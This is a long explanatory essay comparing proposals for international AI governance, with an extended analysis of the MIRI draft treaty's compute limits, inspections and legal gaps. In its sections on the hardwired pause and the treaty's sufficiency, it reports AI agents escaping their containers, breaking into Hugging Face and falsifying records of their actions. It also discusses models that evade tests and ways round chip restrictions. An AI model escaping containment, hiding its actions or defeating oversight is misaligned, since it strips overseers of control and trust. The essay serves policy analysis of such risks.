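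When the nonprofit published its summary, one reader objected that dominant countries rarely give up an advantage, as climate negotiations have shown, and that the United States had recently become less willing to bind itself. The reader suggested that the European Union, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could lead instead. But Scholefield and colleagues say that an effective treaty would have to include the United States and China. Their flexible design addresses uncertainty about the science but does little to win over unwilling governments. Its one political advantage over a cap is that a government that doubts the danger can sign and expect its own companies to pass.

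### The hardwired pause

Factories can still make more chips under a cap or an audit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains why that matters using a scenario called Plan A. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Semafor describes Plan A as a temporary pause in frontier research that would give the industry time to prepare for safe development. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

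Compute keeps growing during those five years, even if both countries comply. Suppose one country could train a significantly better model in two years by secretly diverting a twentieth of its chips. Once its total stock has doubled, it could do so in one year with the same fraction. The other country therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to stop this growth. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in a Project Syndicate op-ed that the Indian business newspaper Mint also published. Fithian and Holliday also explained it in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus.

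Their "hardwired pause" relies on a difference between training and inference. During training, a chip runs data forwards through a model, then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and stores the new weights. Inference needs only the forward step. A chip could therefore be fast at running existing models and very bad at training new ones. The plan would go roughly like this:

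1. Governments halt the production of training-capable chips, the kind that Nvidia makes, using controls on the factories and on the machines and materials they need.
2. Manufacturers make inference-only chips instead, so people can keep using AI and companies can keep selling it.
3. Governments find and register nearly all the existing training-capable chips, and inspectors check that nobody is training frontier models on them.
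4. As inference-only chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones. The pause lasts about ten years, or longer if training methods improve slowly.

Scientists who need training-capable chips could use them in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that they declared and carried out in the open.

The first step is possible because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and ASML depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Governments could halt production if they had to, and for now nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

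*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that finding the chips companies have already bought is much harder than tracking new ones. Fithian replies that businesses leave long paper trails for such expensive equipment, because they lose large tax savings if they don't declare it. Fithian also argues that only very large violations matter. Training GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, probably took more than 100,000 chips four to six months, and it would be difficult to disguise that as another use of the chips.

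That argument is convincing for today's frontier models, but distributed training weakens it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion weights on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but they show that inspectors can't assume a violator will need a single enormous data center.

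#### Can anyone stop an inference-only chip from training?

The closest existing product is probably the HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas. AI Central's *Hardwired* says that Taalas etches the weights of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into the silicon. The company says the chip gives each user about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, roughly nine times as many as the previous leader. Nobody can retrain the etched weights, but the chip also has rewritable memory that can hold adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

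Engineers can also get around the restriction by using forward runs alone to estimate how to change a model's weights, though this takes much more computation. Inference can contribute to training on other machines as well. Ord notes that a laboratory may use its inference compute as part of a more complex training programme. For example, a model can write and check practice problems for its successor.

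Holliday claims that training on these chips might be possible but would be useless in practice, because even a large number of them couldn't efficiently train a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety tests.

This is plausible for a chip like the HC1, which can run only one model. It's less certain for a chip that accepts any approved model, because a government could try to break the mechanism that checks approval. The single-model design also has drawbacks. At eight billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need about 125 HC1s, and they would all become scrap if regulators withdrew their approval. Larger hardwired models may become affordable, since *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a technique that stores weights in the routing of a chip's metal wires. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that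 a pause would make such chips a better investment, because new models would stop replacing old ones.

The transition to new hardware is a bigger problem than the chips themselves. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace what people already own. During those years, the hardwired pause would depend on inspections as much as an ordinary cap would, and Fithian says the inspection tools are still in development.

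Better algorithms could also shorten the pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that monitoring covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so researchers with a secret data centre could still discover more efficient ways to train models. The op-ed in Mint concedes that cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms improve, but argues that both countries would be monitoring each other and would have a lot to lose if the agreement collapsed.

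Finally, a pause leaves today's models running. Trager (2026) recounts in *Foreign Affairs* how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their digital containers in the spring of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, governments need to restrict inference, and limits on training matter less. Cheap inference-only chips would then be a safeguard only if regulators were strict about which models they approved.

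### Red lines

A red line forbids an outcome without specifying how to prevent it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA initiated the best-known proposal of this kind, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, and to enforce the agreement. It gave examples but left the final list to governments.

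Some red lines restrict how people use AI. A ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons, for example, applies to armed forces regardless of how capable the model is. Other red lines restrict a model's own behaviour, such as copying itself without permission. These are harder to write because governments would have to define the behaviour, agree on a test that shows when a model is getting close to it, decide who runs the test, and specify what happens when a model fails.

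*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) recommends a similar combination of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, argues that the two countries wouldn't need to trust each other if each were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

The call has had some response. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, now has a working group on red lines, and Segerie says that CeSIA contributed to the section on AI behaviours in its draft. UNESCO can produce a recognised text on red lines that other bodies can quote. But its recommendations don't bind states, and at the start of December 2026 no enforceable agreement was close.

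One reason is that governments disagree about which dangers are worst. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, writes that the two countries can't yet agree on the most serious risks, let alone how to manage them. Singer, who co-directs the China AI programme at the Carnegie Endowment, also doesn't want them to settle for whatever they can agree on today, because the technology could soon make those rules obsolete.

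Critics of the whole approach worry that the most dangerous model may be the one that can hide its behaviour from the test. Segerie's answer is to combine red lines with evaluations, incident reports, audits and legal liability, none of which has to work perfectly. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a thousand.

But the failures may not be independent. A model that can plan well ahead and recognise when people are testing it might defeat all three safeguards in the same way, and then the combined failure rate could be as high as one in ten. Segerie accepts this, and thinks the best defence is to include safeguards that produce evidence, so that governments become more willing to act if one of them catches a model misbehaving. This is a reasonable bet as long as people can recover from the first serious failure.

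### A standards body modelled on global finance

Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, currently sees little hope that the United States and China will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, published on 3 December 2026, proposes an international organisation that would write safety standards and grade countries on whether their laws meet them, and that governments could set up within months.

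The main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. Its assessors examine whether a country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks themselves. Countries that fall short go on a grey list or a black list. Banks avoid listed countries for fear of enormous fines, which gives those countries a strong reason to improve. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

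For AI, the members would first agree on public standards. These might ban models that pose severe biological risks and require outside safety evaluations. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. Each country would write the standards into its own law, and others could check this by reading it. Members could then refuse to trade AI technology with countries that failed to do so. For example, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

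Reading a country's laws doesn't reveal what its companies are doing. According to a summary of the essay by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Trager proposes that companies that rent out computing power look for and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. A global register of computing power could follow. Trager admits that this wouldn't stop a secret government programme unless states also tracked chips and allowed on-site inspections.

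Wagman (2026), who spent years designing and evaluating FATF standards, made a similar case in May. Wagman calls the system far from perfect but says it changed behaviour on a large scale because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion costly. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* also treats FATF as a precedent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a different model from finance. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026, modelled on the industry-funded organisation that supervises US stockbrokers.

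Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, doubts that such a system can discipline the most powerful countries. The task force spent March 2026 evaluating the United States, which Bullough says had broken its promise to make shell companies more transparent. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* is more hopeful and describes the assessment as one of the few outside checks on Washington that still has real leverage. Disciplining powerful countries would be harder in AI, since the United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Trager would give both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. They would still have to follow the rules, but it's hard to see how a group that needs their consent could blacklist either one.

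Trager replies that the organisation would be worth having even if neither country joined at first, because American and Chinese companies would have to meet its standards to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf, and to keep buying the parts they need from other countries. This would not satisfy sceptics about China. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to prevent their enforcement. A system that grades countries mainly on their published laws is particularly vulnerable to this behaviour.

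### Shared institutions

Some proposals would have states develop advanced AI together. The Multinational AGI Consortium, one of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would concentrate the most advanced AI development in a single international laboratory, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The ban makes plans like this closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than to CERN, the jointly funded European particle physics laboratory that people often compare them with. Whoever ran the laboratory would have extraordinary power.

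The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a milder model, in which countries keep their own facilities and open them to inspectors. Continuations, an investor's blog, suggests equivalents for AI: records of where chips are, routine visits to declared data centres and short-notice inspections when something looks suspicious. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues for a treaty-based body of that name, run by governments with input from experts and civil society. This body would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share technology.

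Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2024 that AI raised too many different problems and involved too many actors for one global body to handle. They expected several overlapping institutions instead. Supporters of a single organisation answer that AI crosses borders and therefore needs common rules. That is a good argument for coordination, but overlapping institutions could also coordinate.

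### What the United States and China would have to accept

The last column of the table lists steps that governments could take before any agreement exists.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it restricts | Who checks | What the US and China concede | What could be done now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Larger models | States, then a new agency | Stronger models, including military ones | Report large chip clusters and rehearse emergency halts |
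| Conditional treaty | A compute threshold, then a failed audit | The project that failed | A network of AI safety institutes | A veto over their leading developers | Give national institutes a legal right to test models |
| Hardwired pause | Entry into force | New training-capable chips, then the old ones | Chip inspectors and factory monitors | About ten years of frontier training | Take a census of chips |
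| Red lines | A banned use or behaviour | That use or behaviour | Still to be agreed | Some military and security uses | Ban the clearest cases in national law |
| Standards body | A country fails its assessment | Trade in AI technology with that country | Other members, using laws and reports from compute providers | Public grading of their laws | Found it by summit declaration |
| CERN or IAEA model | Frontier work, or a declared site | National projects, or undeclared activity | The shared institution | Control of the work, or access to data centres | Try out joint inspections |

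A government could also begin a pause domestically. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States could require companies to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers, as a stopgap until rules allow training to resume safely.

The United States could probably slow down AI development to some extent without losing its lead, although Americans often fear that China would overtake them. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories couldn't follow American work so closely.

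The terms that reassure the United States give China a reason to refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This objection applies especially to the hardwired pause, which would stop the production of training-capable chips while, according to Fithian, all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Fithian and Holliday study a case in which both governments already want to pause, provided that each can verify what the other is doing, and don't try to show that China would accept.

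The American government doesn't currently want an agreement of that kind. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Yet Actualno reports that Trump also said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint safeguards. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to international agencies but not to a deal with Xi. In that case, a bilateral version of the red lines has a better chance than anything that needs a new organisation.

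## How does a draft treaty turn a danger into enforceable rules?

The MIRI draft would give the United States and China joint control of an agreement that every other country could join. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) included the draft in its conference proceedings in July 2026, eight months after it was first published. The draft contains both the rules and explanations of most of the choices behind them, so a reader can see how a feared danger becomes a number that an inspector can check.

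### Articles, notes and precedents

The agreement has 15 articles. Scher and colleagues follow most of them with notes on their choices and a list of earlier treaties or laws that did something similar. The ban on superintelligence follows the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nuclear states promise not to pass on their weapons. Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

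They are careful to treat a precedent only as evidence that governments once accepted a measure of that kind, since such a measure might still fail for AI. Some of the precedents failed in their own field. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and North Korea left the NPT and then tested a nuclear bomb.

Details that will change belong in annexes, which nobody has written yet. The annexes would, for example, define AI chips precisely and describe how to monitor the factories that make them. The authors kept their numbers in the main text to make the rules concrete, but call them guesses that need further study. In a real agreement, the numbers might well move elsewhere, just as the NPT left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. The authors expect that governments would split the draft's contents among several agreements.

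### From superintelligence to training runs

Article I forbids every party from developing or deploying superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't apply that definition, because developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time anyone confirmed that a finished model met the definition, it would be too late.

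The draft agreement avoids the need to prove intent by using a legal presumption. If a developer trains a model beyond the agreement's limits without authorisation, everyone must assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to establish only how much computation took place and whether anyone had approved it. The American consultants of 1946 similarly proposed treating any uranium mine outside international control as a violation, whatever its owner wanted the uranium for.

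The limits themselves depend on training compute:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must submit their code, data and an estimate of the total compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods from an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, although the agreement's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
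- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

The last rule deals with existing models, a problem that a ban on new training can't solve. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those files, but they can try to stop anyone from substantially improving the models.

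Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but they limit training compute because regulators can measure it. Their definition of compute is better than the one in the 2023 draft treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations and so would have missed most frontier training. They count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't stay under the limit by using less precise arithmetic.

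### Why sixteen chips?

The draft also limits hardware, because a limit on training is hard to enforce if anyone can own a large data centre in secret. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Private owners keep their chips, though those with small clusters may have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

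Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are in servers whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre. Limiting total memory to that of 16 H100s makes it harder to spread illegal training across several small clusters.

The authors chose 16 by calculating how long a hidden cluster would need to break the rules. The time is the total compute divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. At 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second each and 40% use, sixteen H100s perform

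16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate they need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues make less cautious assumptions (8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization) and get 7.3 days and two years, respectively.

The table applies both sets of assumptions to larger clusters. The last column shows how soon after the agreement takes effect the authors hope governments will have registered clusters of each size.

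| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (16-bit, 40% use) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40% use) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit, 50% use) | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |

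Under the timetable in an appendix, governments would find clusters of every size except the largest by about the time they could finish an illegal run. But Article V of the agreement gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The appendix allows two years to search for the smallest ones, so a state that followed it could breach the treaty.

The arithmetic also shows that the upper training limit is much harder to break secretly than the lower one. Few people would spend years training a model that would be out of date when it was finished. But somebody with 16 undeclared chips could pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in one to three weeks without an inspector noticing, so that limit depends on people being honest. Scher and colleagues accept this on the grounds that models of that size have so far been harmless.

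If the owners of four small clusters could train one model together over ordinary internet connections, they would cut the five years to about 15 months. Article V forbids linking clusters in this way, and Article VIII bans research into methods that would make it practical.

### Why a fixed threshold decays

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) to show how fast better training methods weaken a fixed limit. The estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability in language models has fallen threefold each year. At that pace, a legal run just under 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

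The hardware limit weakens just as fast. After three years of such progress, a 16-chip cluster could train a model in 67 days that would take it five years today. To keep the original protection, the limit would have to fall to 0.6 H100s, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips. Eventually, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. The authors doubt that anybody could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

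This is their main reason for restricting research. They also worry about sudden advances, which would give regulators no time to lower the limits. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and limits on chips and training compute would then be of little use.

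Article VIII therefore restricts work on more efficient or more capable general-purpose training, on training methods that evade the limits, and on designing or making better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains legal. Each country would need an agency that could punish violators, and foreign officials could interview researchers to check compliance.

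The ban would have to stop most progress, but not all of it. The agreement is meant to last for decades. If secret or accidental discoveries reduced the compute requirement by a factor of only 1.1 each year, the total reduction after 30 years would be about seventeenfold. The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, and under the proposal it would keep testing medium-sized models so that it would notice the change.

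### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, controls the agreement. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto any decision by the technical body. The head of that body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed an agency much closer to a normal UN one. The draft, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave every country one vote in a conference and had a 15-member council decide most questions by majority. It also let a developer go ahead with a medium-sized run if the agency did not respond within 30 days, whereas the later version requires written approval from both powers.

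The change makes the agreement more realistic, because neither power is likely to let 13 other governments decide what its companies may build. But it creates a serious problem with inspections, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. A party that suspects another of hiding something can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, and if the council approves the request, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Approval now requires consensus, whereas the earlier draft required only a simple majority. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this procedure is modeled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The two countries most capable of building superintelligence would therefore be the hardest to inspect against their will, although both would also run their own intelligence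 operations and receive all of the technical body's information.

A country that breaks the rules could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its AI hardware. As a last resort, Article XII lets states take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The article also applies to countries that never joined the treaty.

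A state could leave the treaty after giving a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would remain a legitimate target afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The main benefit of staying would be access to AI hardware, since members couldn't sell chips to outsiders without special permission.

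### The staged path

The authors know that governments won't agree to all this at once. The earlier version advised against beginning with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. The 2025 paper includes a path with six stages, though the authors present it as one possibility and don't recommend it:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and developing inspection methods.
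2. The two governments open secure lines of communication, confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems to each other once a year, and give notice before major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
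6. They build superintelligence safely.

One small part of this now exists in outline, because the United States and China agreed at a summit on 24 September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency measures like this may be the most countries can currently agree on.

It's hard to see how a hotline would lead to stage three. The first two stages require each government to give up little beyond some secrecy, while the third would require them to stop building better models. The proposal doesn't explain what would persuade them to do that. Delay would also undermine the agreement. If the first two stages took three years and training methods kept improving at the historical rate, negotiators would have to set the upper limit at about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to get the effect that 10²⁴ has today.

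### Objections to the draft

The vague research bans are probably the easiest part of the draft to attack. Article VIII covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and two competent researchers could easily disagree about whether a method does that. The exemption for applications doesn't solve the problem, because a more efficient way to train a protein model might also work for a language model. Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify or move the boundary, but the articles give them no right of appeal.

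Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their definition of AI may be too broad. But they argue that a halt can't work without some restriction on research, and that the restriction would directly affect few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers.

They also point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because nuclear weapons research began as a secret government programme, while AI researchers have published their methods for decades and students learn them at university.

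Critics also fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, since it concentrates AI hardware in monitored places, tracks researchers and gives two states control over both. The paper argues that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would see new surveillance powers with little benefit. The paper suggests safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, but apart from strong protection for whistleblowers, including asylum, the draft articles include little of this.

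The treaty's drawbacks are difficult to weigh because the authors don't estimate their size. They accept that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. To limit these losses, the treaty would let people keep using existing models and let factories keep making chips. The authors argue that the size of the danger justifies the losses that remain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Whether readers find large losses reasonable will depend on whether they put the chance closer to 10% or to one in a million.

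Some people who take the danger seriously still want a shorter halt, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, since early systems might not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones might be too dangerous to rely on. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. They leave the exact conditions open, so a government that signed wouldn't know what would end the halt.

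Another objection is that the draft is too lenient. It allows huge data centres to keep operating, and a country that expelled the inspectors could finish an illegal training run on 100,000 chips in an afternoon. Building superintelligence would take much longer than one such run, but other countries would still have little time to react. If states instead destroyed their chips and closed the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors considered this option but decided the extra safety wasn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI.

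Finally, no government powerful enough to bring about the agreement wants it. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (AP, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, sees no prospect of an arms-control agreement on powerful models, because China would regard one as a form of containment.

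The authors concede the point for now but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger. Current politics can't disprove this prediction, because it is about what leaders would do if they changed their minds. But it does mean that the draft depends on someone else to persuade them.

### Does "if implemented today" still hold?

In November 2025 the authors called their agreement technically sufficient "if implemented today", and the IASEAI abstract repeated the phrase unchanged in July 2026. The field moves so fast that an agreement that was sufficient in November might not have been sufficient by July.

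The training limit has become too loose, as the authors expected. They set it slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a legal run could have produced a similar model by August 2026, so the original safety margin has gone. Negotiators could easily restore it by lowering the limit to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

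Existing models are a more serious problem. The agreement would let people keep running models trained before it took effect, because in August 2025 the authors saw no clear sign that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures.

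Events in 2026 suggest that developers are close to this point and may have already passed it. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found weaknesses in its software faster than any person could have, and Trager reports that the agents also found a way to falsify records of their actions. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

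The draft's rules are particularly hard to enforce against automated research. Article VIII bans certain research no matter who does it, so an owner who set a model to work on better training methods would be breaking the rules. But the proposed checks focus on people, through interviews, employment records and auditors in high-risk organisations. A model could do the same work in a declared data centre where it is permitted to run. The authors say it's much easier to detect the training of a new model than dangerous work by an existing one. As a fallback, Article VII lets the technical body have chips switched off if it can't tell what they are doing, but using that power widely would remove much of the benefit meant to make the agreement acceptable.

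The claim of sufficiency was therefore plausible when first made but is weaker now. An agreement signed in December 2026 would need a lower training limit and an additional article on what existing models may do.

### What international lawyers would add

The earlier version describes its authors as "not well-versed in international law". Lawyers have since taken up the subject, notably in the online law and security journal Just Security. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) contends that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Including deployment matters because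 the MIRI draft largely leaves existing models alone.

Some lawyers start by asking whether governments should use international law for AI at all, as *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) does.

#### Legal form

The MIRI text is incomplete as a treaty. It sets deadlines that run from the day the agreement enters into force, but does not specify how it enters into force, how states join, or whether they can exclude particular provisions. The wording is also less clear than in the earlier version, which was called a treaty and used "shall", the word treaty lawyers conventionally use to mark a binding duty. The later version is called an agreement, and many of its sentences describe what each party "does" or "does not" do. It still reads as binding overall, but a state that wanted to avoid an obligation could argue that this wording does not create one.

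The MIRI draft's amendment rule is also a problem, because two governments could rewrite the entire agreement for all the others. The Executive Council can change any article by consensus, and the change then applies to every party. The Montreal Protocol also lets a majority bind a minority, but only when adjusting controls on chemicals already listed.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a convention, Singapore a framework convention and Britain a set of global principles, according to Regroup Playbook. A framework convention would suit the staged path best, because states would first accept general duties and a procedure for meeting, then add binding limits in later protocols, as they did for the ozone layer.

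#### Existing obligations

States already have legal duties that apply to AI. An article in Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies, and notes that the International Court of Justice has applied the prohibition on the use of force to all weapons, whatever technology they use.

That prohibition is a problem for Article XII. The paper justifies Protective Actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack, and even those who would allow it usually require the attack to be imminent. A training run in another country is hard to fit into either reading. Members of the agreement might be able to waive their right to complain, but non-members would not have done so, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

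Precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 don't help much here. They show that powerful states sometimes carry out such attacks, but lawyers dispute whether the strikes were legal.

#### Liability

The draft punishes violations but has no rule on who pays for damage. If a country bombed a data centre on faulty intelligence, or an inspector leaked a company's trade secrets, the council could reprimand the state responsible, but the victim would have no claim under the agreement. A 1972 convention addresses this problem for space objects by requiring the state that launches one to pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. A similar rule for AI could give even governments that doubt the danger from superintelligence a reason to supervise their developers closely.

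#### Domestic law

A treaty binds states, but private companies own most of the chips, so each country would need its own laws to carry out the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998 and amended the Clean Air Act to comply with the Montreal Protocol. They suggest that the US government could move privately owned chips into monitored facilities by using its power to take private property for public use, as long as it paid compensation.

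The research ban would be harder to defend in an American court, because the Constitution protects freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nobody knows whether the nuclear secrecy law would have survived, and a ban on publishing algorithms would face the same challenge.

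Congress would also have to agree. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calculates that a strong AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. After the elections of November 2026, the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate and a president who wanted to ratify it.

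Wiblin thinks that some narrower measures could win large majorities in both parties, including whistleblower protections and stricter controls on chip exports to China. The MIRI draft also includes whistleblower protections and export controls, but its controls are aimed at countries that refuse to join. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and China would be one of the first two members. Wiblin expects tighter controls to strengthen the American position in any treaty negotiation, and they might if the United States were prepared to lift them once China signed.

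## How could states check that others comply?

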